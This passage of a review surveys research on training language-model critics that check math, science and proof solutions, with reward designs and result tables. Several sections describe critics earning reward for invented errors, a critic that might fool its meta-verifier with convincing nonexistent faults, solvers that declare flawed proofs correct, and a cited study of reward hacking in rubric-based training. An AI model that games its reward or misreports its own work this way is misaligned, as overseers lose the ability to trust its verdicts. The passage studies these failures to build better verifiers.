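> Expected reward for rejecting = p × (1 + q)
>
> Expected reward for accepting = 1 − p

Rejecting an answer earns a higher expected reward when p, the probability that the answer is wrong, is greater than 1 ÷ (2 + q), where q is the share of revisions that succeed. If half of all revisions succeed, the critic maximizes its expected reward by rejecting any answer that it thinks is more than 40% likely to be wrong. A better solver would lower this threshold, so the reward could make a critic too strict.

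Tang, Xiang and colleagues measured how many answers were right after one round of criticism and revision, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both solver and critic:

| Critic | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuned only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| 600 steps of verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| 900 steps of verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
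| 600 steps of verdict reward, then 300 with both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the verdict reward. With the same number of training steps, the revision reward added another 1.3 to 2.1 points. The benefit was even less clear for a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The whole method raised its AIME25 accuracy from 49.1% to 56.3%, but the final 300 steps added only 1.2 points of that, and its scores on the other two tests fell by 0.7 and 0.1 points.

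The critics also got better at locating errors, although their training used no step labels. On ProcessBench, the Qwen critic scored 68.0, up from 49.7 before training, and the DeepSeek critic scored 77.1, up from 68.8. Longer reasoning may explain some of the improvement, since the Qwen critic's responses grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens.

A solver can also use the critic's verdicts to filter its answers instead of revising them. When the DeepSeek critic reviewed 64 attempts and discarded those it judged wrong before a majority vote, accuracy on AIME25 rose from 62.0% to 68.1%. The gain with the Qwen critic was much smaller, from 23.3% to 24.4%.

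### Teaching discrimination first

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined what happens when revision is the only source of reward. They tried three rules on school problems from GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-3B:

| Solver's answer before and after the critique | Reward for a right final answer | Reward for improvement | Reward for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
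| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When the team rewarded either correct final answers or improvement, the critic became too conservative. It spoiled fewer correct answers but didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. When they rewarded correction, the critic became too aggressive. It repaired more wrong answers but risked spoiling more correct ones. Under each of the three rules, the critic got better at judging either correct or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

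None of these rules scores the verdict itself. If a critic rejects a correct answer for an invented reason and the solver ignores the criticism, the critic still earns full reward because the final answer is right. Solvers often ignore bad criticism, as Gemini did in Tanveer's olympiad experiment.

Xi and colleagues therefore trained *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, before helpfulness. For the first 500 steps, the critic earned a reward only for correct verdicts. For the next 500, it earned a reward of 1 when the revised answer was right and another 0.2 when its verdict was correct, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The critic could still earn the full reward without correctly identifying the error.

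These are the results for the larger of the two main models, Qwen2.5-7B:

| | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's accuracy, no critic | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Solver's accuracy, fine-tuned critic | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Solver's accuracy, Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Verdict accuracy, fine-tuned critic | 67.6% | 79.4% | 68.7% |
| Verdict accuracy, Critique-RL | 85.2% | 90.4% | 78.1% |

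With the reward-trained critic, the solver's accuracy averaged 9.0 points higher than with no critic and 7.3 points higher than with a critic trained only by imitation. On TheoremQA, a harder held-out set based on university theorems, accuracy rose only from 19.4% without a critic to 21.4% with one.

Leaving out either stage lowered the solver's accuracy by only a few points. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, the full method reached 48.6% accuracy, while skipping the first stage gave 47.6% and stopping after it gave 45.9%. Removing the second stage's verdict reward and drift penalty lowered the solver's accuracy to 47.3% and verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%. Repeating both stages raised the solver's accuracy to 51.0%. The main experiments used small models and mostly problems well below olympiad level, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would help a frontier critic.

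### Learning from a weaker critic

A successful revision can also serve as a filter on critiques. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used it to train a solver on the feedback of a weaker model. In their reasoning experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base answered multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base criticised its answers. The team kept a critique only if it passed two filters:

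- The solver's revised answer had to be correct.
- A check against a rubric had to find the critique relevant and useful as guidance for revision.

The team added the rubric check because a solver may reach the right answer even after a vague or irrelevant critique. They then trained the solver to behave without a critique as it would with one. At each point in its original answer, training moved the solver's next-token probabilities closer to those it gave when the critique was in its input.

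Average accuracy over eight attempts at 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth pass through the training questions, but fell back to 39.3% by the tenth. The gain at the peak is about five more correct answers per 121 questions. The peak somewhat overstates the benefit because it is the best of ten results on the same questions. Jin and colleagues note that training on science questions was much less stable than training on a separate instruction-following task.

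Neither filter directly checks whether the diagnosis is true. A critique of an answer that was already right can also pass, as long as the solver keeps the answer and the rubric check rates the critique as useful. The weak critic can work without the right answers, but the filtering requires them, so the method still depends on reliable answers for training.

Critiques from a weaker model also gave some help without any training. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.0% of 60 AIME problems by itself, but with its critiques the stronger Qwen3-8B went from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of only two problems.

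### Rewarding a sound explanation

To stop critics from earning rewards for invented errors, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to grade their explanations:

1. They trained an initial critic with the score reward.
2. Experts graded the quality of its critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The meta-verifier learned to predict these grades, using the same kind of reward as the critic.
4. The team trained the critic again, with the meta-verifier's grade as part of its reward.

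Under the grading instructions, a critique gets 0 if all the faults it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all the reported faults are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or the score it assigns doesn't match the faults it found.

The critic's new reward is a product:

> Reward = format reward × score reward × explanation grade

A zero in any part makes the whole reward zero. Assuming the meta-verifier grades correctly, the four critiques of the x² = 3x solution would now earn:

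| Critique | Score reward | Explanation grade | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the lost solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims that 3² is 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the lost solution but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reports no errors | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A critique that reports no errors gets an explanation grade of 1 because the meta-verifier is instructed to check only the faults that a critique reports. It must treat a critique with no reported faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the score reward penalises missed errors, and only when they change the score. A critic can therefore earn full reward for reporting one real fatal error while missing another earlier in the proof. It can also earn full reward for approving a valid proof on false grounds, because the meta-verifier ignores anything positive that a critique says about a proof.

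On proofs held back from training, the average explanation grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. If the grades are right, the new reward improved the explanations.

However, the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also supplied those grades. The grades would also have risen if the critic had learned to describe nonexistent faults convincingly enough to fool the meta-verifier, or to report only its safest objections, since the explanation grade does not penalize omissions. Experts could grade critiques from before and after training to show how much of the rise reflects better critiques.

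Evidence from a related task shows that a model's reward can rise while independent judgements of its work get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained to write answers that satisfy a rubric. The judge used in training gave credit for criteria that stronger judges considered unmet. Even when a strong judge provided the reward, the trained model won comparisons based on the rubric but lost when similar judges compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, its answers became 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less factually correct, and their overall quality fell by 1.02. The experiment tested answers rather than critiques, so it shows a risk in evaluating a model with the judge that rewarded it, but doesn't show that DeepSeek's critic got worse.

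### A solver that criticises its own proof

Shao and colleagues used the trained critic to reward a solver. When they asked the solver to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call its work correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well:

> Solver's reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score reward × explanation grade for the self-assessment)

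The critic scores the proof, and the meta-verifier's rules determine the explanation grade. A solver that writes a fatally flawed proof and accurately explains the flaw earns 0.24, while one that declares the same proof perfect earns 0. A valid proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. But if the critic misses a fatal flaw, a solver that declares its flawed proof perfect also earns 1.

Experts marked the finished system's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120. These marks are better evidence than the meta-verifier's grades because they came from people, and a system guided by a poor critic would have been unlikely to earn them. But the system generated and checked very large numbers of proofs for each problem, so the marks don't show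 how much the explanation reward contributed.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the solver improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the critic needs newly labelled proofs to keep up. Experts take longer to label these. Shao and colleagues first used multiple critiques to help the experts, then automated the process:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of a new proof.
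2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a fault several times, and the critique survives if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score survive, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining cases or sends them to experts.

For example, suppose the critic writes eight critiques of a proof, and a label of 0 requires at least two critiques that score it 0 to survive checking. If three critiques give the proof 0 and two of those survive, the label is 0. If only one survives, the case is unresolved. If all the reported faults are unfounded, the proof counts as valid.

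The procedure assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

Repeated critiques make the critic less likely to miss an error by chance, but they don't help with an error it never recognises. A proof with such an error gets the label 1, and the next version of the critic earns a reward for accepting it. The loop could reinforce the critic's blind spots while its measured accuracy on automatically labelled proofs stays high.

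### Verdict and explanation rewards on the same proofs

Kong and colleagues compared the two rewards while building the critic that grades proofs for AdvancedMathBench. They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B and collected about 2,000 expert annotations. Their meta-verifier had access to the experts' analysis, so it could penalise missed errors as well as invented ones. However, this method required an expert analysis of every training proof.

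The explanation reward used the four credit levels described earlier, so a critic still received 0.5 for rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason. It received 1 for accepting a valid proof, and it could receive full reward on a flawed proof even if it missed errors after the first fatal one.

The team added one component at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

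| Version of the critic | Catch rate | Valid-acceptance rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.6% | 76.1% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward only | 67.3% | 65.5% | 66.4 |
| Explanation reward instead | 72.1% | 66.1% | 69.0 |
| Explanation reward, more expert annotations | 79.8% | 56.8% | 66.4 |
| The same, with added positive examples | 77.0% | 81.4% | 79.1 |

Rewarding the critic for its verdicts made it catch 15.7 percentage points more of the flawed proofs but accept 10.6 points fewer of the valid ones. Rewarding it for its explanations raised the share of flawed proofs it caught from 67.3% to 72.1% and left the share of valid proofs it accepted about the same. This gain is modest, and the test had only 94 proofs. If about half of them were flawed, as in the full collection, the critic caught roughly two more flawed proofs.

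This comparison scores only the critics' verdicts. The scores suggest that rewarding explanations can improve error detection, which DeepSeek's experiment did not find, but they don't show whether the explanations improved. Scoring both critics' explanations on these 94 proofs would show that.

The extra annotations covered difficult proofs on which the untrained critic's verdicts had varied, and most were flawed. Training on them made the critic reject proofs too often. It caught more errors but accepted only slightly more than half of the valid proofs, and its balanced F1 fell back to the level reached with the verdict reward alone.

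To restore the balance, the team had the original solvers repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections. Strong models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, checked the repairs, and about 1,200 that passed became positive examples. The valid-acceptance rate rose by 24.6 points, while the catch rate fell by only 2.8. Balanced F1 rose by 12.7 points, compared with 2.6 from switching from verdict to explanation rewards, so on this test the mix of valid and flawed proofs in the training data mattered more than the choice of reward. Some of the repaired proofs may still be flawed, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 each missed more than a quarter of the flawed proofs in the main test.

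The trained critic was already ahead of GPT-5.5 before the team required repeated checks to agree. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 caught slightly more errors (80.0%) but accepted only 63.2% of the valid proofs, for a balanced F1 of 70.6. These scores are not comparable with those from the main test, where the untrained Intern model accepted 95.2% of valid proofs, compared with 76.1% here. The grading system also gives its critic a reference solution, which the critics in the main test did not have.

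Kong and colleagues describe the result as generalisation to unseen proofs. Many of the training proofs were new attempts at problems from the same benchmark, so the critic's training may have included other proofs of the test problems. Its advantage over GPT-5.5 could be smaller on new problems.

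## Why training helps some kinds of problem more than others

Most of the critics in the last two sections were trained on mathematics problems with a single final answer, because a program can easily check those answers. Developers also want to use critics on graduate science, computer code and proofs. Recchia and colleagues call it an open question whether a model that learned to check steps in mathematics, where errors are relatively unambiguous, will also find errors in medicine, law, language or biology. So far, training has made some critics much better at one kind of problem and hardly changed their performance on another.

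The effect of training can be measured only by comparing the same critic before and after it. Comparing two different trained critics can be badly misleading. For example, Tang, Xiang and colleagues list average ProcessBench scores of 77.1 for the stronger, 14-billion-parameter version of RefCritic and 50.0 for the much larger SCRIT critic. But the model behind RefCritic scored 68.8 before it was trained as a critic, so training accounts for only 8.3 of the 27.1 points between them. The SCRIT score also comes from a stricter test, in which the critic had to correct the error as well as find it.

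### Easy and hard mathematics

These are ProcessBench scores before and after training, with the easiest problems on the left:

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIT (Qwen2.5-72B) | 68.9 → 80.2 | 50.9 → 60.0 | 25.5 → 32.5 | 20.0 → 27.8 |
| RefCritic (Qwen2.5-14B) | 61.7 → 81.9 | 52.6 → 71.2 | 43.1 → 60.7 | 41.3 → 58.1 |
| RefCritic (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B) | 75.9 → 86.3 | 76.2 → 82.0 | 63.6 → 72.3 | 59.6 → 67.6 |

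Measured in points, the gains from training shrink surprisingly little as problems get harder. RefCritic's Qwen version gained 20.2 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 16.8 on the harder Omni-MATH. Those gains closed 53% of the gap between its original score and 100 on GSM8K, but only 29% on Omni-MATH. For SCRIT, the figures were 36% and 10%. Training helped on hard problems too, but the critics were still much further from reliable on them than on easy ones.

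Problem difficulty can't be the only factor. SCRIT gained 9.1 points on the MATH problems in ProcessBench but only 0.9 points on PRM800K, from 23.7 to 24.6. Both sets use MATH problems, so the difference must come from the solutions or from how people labelled them.

Tang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of SCRIT's training problems. They counted how many different final answers their seven solver models had given to each problem and treated disagreement as a sign of difficulty. Each version of the critic below trained on 10,000 critiques:

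| Training problems | Error identification (F1) | Right answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.8 | 53.0% |
| Mixed difficulty | 40.2 | 56.8% |
| Easiest first | 42.3 | 56.2% |
| Hardest first | 38.1 | 55.8% |
| GSM8K and MATH only | 38.8 | 55.4% |

Training on the easier problems produced a critic that was better at finding errors, though slightly worse at correcting them. Its ability to find errors barely improved with training on the hardest problems. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model writes more precise critiques of simpler problems. However, restricting the training to GSM8K and MATH, which leaves out the olympiad problems, lowered both scores, so the critic seems to have needed variety as well. Each setting has a single score and most differences are one or two points, so some of them may be due to chance.

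### Science and code

RefCritic trained a critic only on mathematics, then tested it on GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The table shows how many answers the solver got right after revising them with help from either the untrained critic or the trained one. The solver and the critic started from the same model.

| Test | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
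|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 14.5% → 21.2% | 50.0% → 56.3% |
| AIME24 | 13.7% → 23.0% | 70.5% → 72.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8% → 55.7% | 78.8% → 80.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 19.5% → 20.0% | 57.7% → 59.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.9% → 22.9% | 52.4% → 54.1% |

(The paper's table of science and code results appears to have the names of the two trained critics swapped. The pairing here follows the solvers' starting scores and the paper's text.)

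Training raised Qwen's scores by 6.7 to 9.9 points on the three mathematics tests, 2.0 on code and only 0.5 on science, so the skill it learned seems not to extend beyond mathematics. DeepSeek's results don't fit that interpretation, because its gains on science and code are about as large as its gain on OlympiadBench.

The DeepSeek critic's verdicts also helped more on science than its advice did. When it discarded answers it judged wrong before a majority vote over 16 attempts, accuracy on GPQA was 65.1%, compared with 60.6% using the untrained critic. This 4.5-point gain was nearly three times the gain from revision. A solver that lacks the relevant scientific knowledge may be unable to use good advice, but removing wrong answers can still improve the vote.

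In the Critique-RL experiments, difficulty mattered more than whether the critic had trained on the task. Xi and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter critic raised the solver's accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on two problem sets that the critic had not trained on. The gain was 9.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, but only 2.0 on the harder TheoremQA. Compared with a critic trained only by imitation, the gains were 6.7 points on SVAMP and 0.9 on TheoremQA.

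SCRIT's average gain on science problems comes mostly from one test, MMLU-STEM. After training on mathematics critiques, the critic's accuracy at correcting a mix of right and wrong solutions rose by an average of 8.6 points over three science sets. It rose from 42.1% to 64.7% on MMLU-STEM, which has multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, and from 85.2% to 90.1% on ARC-C, which has school science questions. On GPQA, it fell from 31.1% to 29.5%. Without MMLU-STEM, the average gain is 1.7 points.

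Training worked better when the critiques covered the subject being tested. A second version of SCRIT, trained on 10,000 critiques of science problems, averaged 67.4% on the three science sets, compared with 61.4% for the version trained on 170,000 mathematics critiques and 52.8% for the untrained model. On mathematics, the science-trained version averaged 61.8%, less than a point behind the mathematics-trained version's 62.5%. (The paper reports 64.5% for the mathematics-trained version, but its scores for the five mathematics sets average 62.5%.) Some of what a critic learns therefore seems to carry over between subjects, since science critiques helped with mathematics, but a small number of critiques in the tested subject added a good deal more.

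### A solver that responds to criticism

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains on science, but it trains the solver instead of a critic. The solver answers a question, receives a message that challenges, questions or supports its answer, and then answers again. The messages are templates that contain no scientific information. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer.

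| Accuracy after the message | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 53.0% → 61.0% | 60.0% → 69.5% |
| Biomedicine | 23.8% → 35.5% | 31.4% → 41.3% |
| Earth science | 37.6% → 58.0% | 44.8% → 56.0% |

Earth science gained more than twice as much as chemistry with the smaller base model, but all three subjects gained between 9.5 and 11.2 points with the larger one. The subjects alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap seen with the smaller model.

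Part of the improvement came from a separately trained model that reads the exchange and chooses the final answer. Training the 9-billion-parameter solver raised its average accuracy from 45.4% to 53.0%, and adding this model raised it to 55.6%. Training also lowered the share of questions on which the solver abandoned a right answer from 2.7% to 1.7%, but adding the model raised that share to 4.6%. These results show that a solver can learn to re-examine its own answers in science. The experiment didn't test whether a critic can learn to find someone else's errors.

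### Multiple choice, summaries and proofs

There is much less evidence on whether a task's format, apart from its difficulty, affects how much training helps. Xi and colleagues trained their critics on three problem sets, of which only AQuA, a set of algebra questions, is multiple-choice. Compared with imitation alone, their method raised the 7-billion-parameter critic's verdict accuracy by 17.6 points on MATH, 11.0 on GSM8K and 9.4 on AQuA. The smaller critic's gains followed the same order. A solver can pick the right option after bad reasoning, which would make the label "right" less reliable for multiple-choice questions. This may explain the smaller gain on AQuA, but the three sets also differ in other ways.

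Xi and colleagues also tried their method on summaries of news articles, which have no single right answer. A reward model scored each summary, and the critic learned to predict the score. Its average error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 points. This is a large improvement in predicting the reward model's scores, but it is little evidence that the critic can find real faults.

The main before-and-after result for proofs comes from AdvancedMathBench, where training on expert labels raised balanced F1 from 61.5 to 79.1. RefCritic removed proofs and multiple-choice questions from its training problems, and neither it nor SCRIT nor Critique-RL tested critics on expert-graded proofs. It is therefore still unknown how much training on final answers improves a critic's ability to judge proofs.

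### Slips and shared false beliefs

The gains may be uneven because critics learn to rework calculations. If a solution contains 17 × 6 = 92, a critic only has to multiply again to get 102. But if a solution relies on the false claim that every continuous function has a derivative at some point, a critic that also treats the claim as true will approve the step however often it rereads it. If so, training should help most where errors are mainly slips, and least where the solver and critic accept the same false claim.

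The large gains on GSM8K and SVAMP and the small gain on TheoremQA fit this prediction. He and colleagues also found that most untrained critics recognised calculation errors best and strategy errors worst, which is consistent with it.

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), an older test, points the other way. It had 17 models judge about 3,800 solutions across mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and simple algorithmic tasks. The models were better at judging solutions than producing them in mathematics and code, but worse on the algorithmic tasks, which involved counting the objects in a list or repeating words according to instructions. This is surprising because recounting a list should be about the easiest check there is. These models came before the current generation that reasons at length, so the result may no longer hold.

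Two cases from the *ReCrit* experiments show how hard it is to tell the two kinds of error apart from outside. In the first, the solver had to count the carbon signals of cubane-1,3-dicarboxylic acid, a cube of carbon atoms with acid groups at diagonally opposite corners of one face. It assumed too much symmetry and answered 3. When asked to verify its answer, it recounted four kinds of cage carbon plus the acid carbons and correctly answered 5. In the second, the solver had to identify what drives the population growth of a desert shrub. It first relied on the general idea that survival matters most in harsh dunes, then switched to the correct option, that the plant spreads mainly by cloning itself. This question left nothing to recalculate, so the solver may have remembered the relevant study, or it may just have tried another option after being challenged.

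A direct test would be to ask the critic separately whether each false claim is true, then compare how training changes its catch rate on slips and on errors it labeled true. None of these teams sorted their before-and-after results this way.

### Cleaner labels from checkable answers

If training label quality explains the uneven gains, critics should improve most on problems with easily checked answers, but should also improve on proofs when trained on good labels.

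In SCRIT's training data, 91.7% of critiques passed the automatic check when the seven solvers gave the fewest different answers to a problem, compared with 15.5% when all seven answers differed. A model also supplied the reference answers, which are probably least reliable where solvers disagree most. SCRIT may therefore have learned so little from the hardest problems because their critiques and reference answers were worse, not because models can't learn to detect hard errors.

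The process reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained give stronger support. Replacing sampled labels with a smaller set of human labels cut the gap between the models' GSM8K and Omni-MATH scores from 54 points to 24.

The AdvancedMathBench critic is evidence for the second half, because expert labels made it much better at judging proofs, at least for problems like those it had trained on. Of the five explanations here, label quality has the best support from experiments that changed the training.

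### Wrong lines and missing cases

Some errors are in a single line of a solution, while others are omissions, only some of which affect the final answer. If a solver misses the solution x = 0 to x² = 3x, the incomplete answer shows that something went wrong. But a proof that omits one of three cases still ends with the statement to be proved. A critic rewarded for predicting whether a final answer is right will therefore get practice with omissions that change the answer, but little with those that don't.

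Systems' difficulty with missing steps in *MAMath-Bench* is consistent with this, but those results describe critics at one point in time and don't show which errors training teaches them to find.

Kong and colleagues compare the errors GPT-5.5 makes with the errors it misses. They sorted its 94 failed attempts at writing proofs and found 41 errors of strategy, 26 of reasoning and only two of structure, such as an incomplete argument. Yet as a critic it missed 25 proofs with structural errors. They conclude that a model that can avoid an error can't necessarily detect it in another proof. That may be true, but the counts aren't enough to establish it without the number of structural errors that GPT-5.5 caught.

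### Solving a problem and checking a solution

A critic may also fail because it lacks the knowledge to solve the problem. If the strong form of this explanation is right, critics can check only what they can solve, and training them in criticism will help little where they lack that knowledge.

Kong and colleagues compared models' ability to write proofs with their ability to judge them, using 31 doctoral-level problems. Each model wrote its own proofs, which the team's trained critic graded, and judged 91 proofs from other attempts at the same problems. Scores for judging flawed proofs include credit for the explanation, as in the team's stricter scoring.

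| Model | Problems solved | Score on flawed proofs | Valid-acceptance rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 62.1% | 63.7 | 53.3% | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 47.2 | 96.5% | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 63.0 | 68.5% | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 41.4 | 99.5% | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 58.5 | 81.5% | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 32.5 | 95.9% | 48.5 |

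The team measured how closely the models' ranking as solvers matched their ranking as critics, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Across all 11 entries, solving correlated at 0.784 with the rate of rejecting flawed proofs but at −0.492 with the rate of accepting valid ones, so better solvers tended to reject more proofs of both kinds. The correlation with solving was only 0.214 for balanced F1 and about −0.16 for the ordinary average of the two rates.

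The results for gpt-oss-120b count against the strong form of the explanation. The model solved fewer than 6% of the problems, yet its two rates average 64%, which is better than chance and GPT-5.5's 58%. It may have caught only the more obvious errors, but it could recognize some bad proofs without being able to prove the theorem itself.

Ten of the 11 entries scored higher on flawed proofs in this doctoral subset than in the full test, so harder problems did not simply make critics miss more errors. GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs rose from 55.1 to 63.7, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 78.9% to 53.3%. It appears to reject proofs more readily when they are difficult for it.

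Pandit and colleagues made a different comparison on olympiad problems, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to judge their own solutions. For each problem, they compared the *solve rate*, the share of steps the model wrote correctly, with the *verification rate*, the share it judged accurately. The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, which they take as a hopeful sign that a critic needn't be as powerful as the solver.

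A critic's verification rate exceeds the solve rate whenever it catches more wrong steps than it wrongly rejects right ones. Suppose a solution has ten steps and six are right. A critic that approves all ten judges six correctly, so its verification rate equals the solve rate even though it has checked nothing. If it catches two of the four wrong steps and wrongly rejects one right step, it judges seven correctly and exceeds the solve rate, even though it misses half the errors. Pandit and colleagues also found that critics' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve very hard problems, and they suggest that some minimum solving ability may be necessary.

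In Lin and colleagues' 2024 test, judging ability also rose almost linearly with solving ability. But the models tested ranged from very weak to GPT-4, and almost any two abilities will rise together across such a range. Among the strong models of 2026, solving ability is much less useful for predicting which model will be the better critic.

Training can help a critic judge answers from a solver with far more knowledge. In one Critique-RL experiment, a critic built on Qwen2.5-7B judged MATH answers by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times its size. Its verdicts were 80.2% accurate after imitation and 89.2% accurate after reward training, but its advice raised the solver's accuracy by only about one point. A critic's lack of knowledge may limit its ability to suggest corrections more than its ability to reject wrong answers.

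### A change in strictness

Training can also appear to help some subjects and harm others when all it has done is make the critic stricter. One intermediate version of the AdvancedMathBench critic shows how large this effect can be. Before training, the model accepted 76.1% of valid proofs and caught 51.6% of flawed ones. After training on extra annotations, most of them of flawed proofs, it accepted 56.8% and caught 79.8%. Suppose it judges one subject in which 80% of the solutions are valid and another in which 80% are flawed:

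> **80% valid**
>
> Before: 0.8 × 76.1 + 0.2 × 51.6 = 71.2% of verdicts right
>
> After: 0.8 × 56.8 + 0.2 × 79.8 = 61.4% of verdicts right
>
> **80% flawed**
>
> Before: 0.2 × 76.1 + 0.8 × 51.6 = 56.5% of verdicts right
>
> After: 0.2 × 56.8 + 0.8 × 79.8 = 75.2% of verdicts right

The same change lowers accuracy by about 10 points in the first subject and raises it by about 19 in the second. It lowers accuracy when more than 59% of the solutions are valid and raises it when fewer are. The critic accepts valid proofs and rejects flawed ones at the same rates in both subjects, so the accuracies alone could wrongly suggest that it had learned the second subject and forgotten the first. Balanced accuracy rose from 63.9% to 68.3%, so the critic became somewhat better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones, but the main change is that it rejects proofs more often.

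The most striking transfer result in the Critique-RL experiments could come entirely from the critic rejecting more answers. When the critic judged TheoremQA answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, its verdict accuracy was 24.4% after imitation and 51.1% after reward training. The solver got only 21.6% of the questions right, so a critic would score 21.6% by accepting every answer and 78.4% by rejecting every answer, and it could reach 51.1% by rejecting about half at random. The solver's accuracy after revision hardly changed, rising from 29.8% to 30.4%.

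On MATH-500, which contains the kind of problem the critic had trained on, its accuracy rose from 83.4% to 93.0%. Strictness can't explain this improvement. The same solver got 84.6% of the answers right, so rejecting more answers at random would have lowered the critic's accuracy. To be wrong on only 7.0% of answers, the critic must have caught at least 54% of the wrong ones and accepted at least 91% of the right ones, so it had learned to tell them apart.

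SCRIT's results seem to divide in a similar way. Tang and colleagues tested it on a set of wrong solutions and on a balanced mix of right and wrong ones. If half of the mix was right, and the wrong half was like the all-wrong set, one can estimate how often a right solution still had the right answer after the critic's review:

| Question set | Wrong solutions corrected | Right solutions still right (estimate) |
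|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.5% → 88.3% | 97% → 100% |
| ARC-C | 80.6% → 86.7% | 90% → 94% |
| MMLU-STEM | 27.4% → 50.7% | 57% → 79% |
| MATH | 51.1% → 66.0% | 93% → 85% |
| College Math | 27.6% → 32.6% | 74% → 68% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5% → 27.0% | 70% → 66% |
| Minerva Math | 15.7% → 23.4% | 79% → 68% |
| GPQA | 16.3% → 25.3% | 46% → 34% |

The trained critic did better on both correct and incorrect solutions in GSM8K and ARC-C, the easiest sets, and in MMLU-STEM. On the other five sets, it fixed more incorrect solutions but apparently also made more correct ones wrong. DeepCritic similarly improved on both kinds of solution in GSM8K after training, but accepted fewer correct solutions in OlympiadBench.

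A critic can raise its score on some metrics by rejecting more solutions. Lin and colleagues used the ordinary F1 score, with flawed solutions as the positive cases. About 52% of their solutions were flawed, so a critic that rejected everything would score about 68. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to critique, scored 65.3, while GPT-3.5 scored 51.4 under the same kind of prompt. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that critique training works, but Auto-J could have gained the same lead by being quicker to reject.

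A critic can also improve on valid and flawed proofs at the same time, as the AdvancedMathBench critic did once its training included repaired proofs. It then judged 81.4% of valid proofs and 77.0% of flawed ones correctly. Compared with the untrained model, its overall accuracy would be about 9 points higher where 80% of proofs are valid and about 21 points higher where 80% are flawed. The second gain is larger because the untrained model had more room to improve at rejecting flawed proofs than at accepting valid ones.

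## Longer reasoning, repeated checks and outside tools

Retraining a critic requires labelled solutions and access to the model itself, and most people who use critics have neither. They can still use more computation on each solution by letting the critic reason for longer or by running it several times. They can also use software that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement for some of the checking.

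### Longer reasoning and majority votes

Pandit and colleagues tried both ways of using more computation on their olympiad solutions. They calculated balanced F1 over individual steps, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones for whole solutions. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 improved by about 12%, to 85.8.

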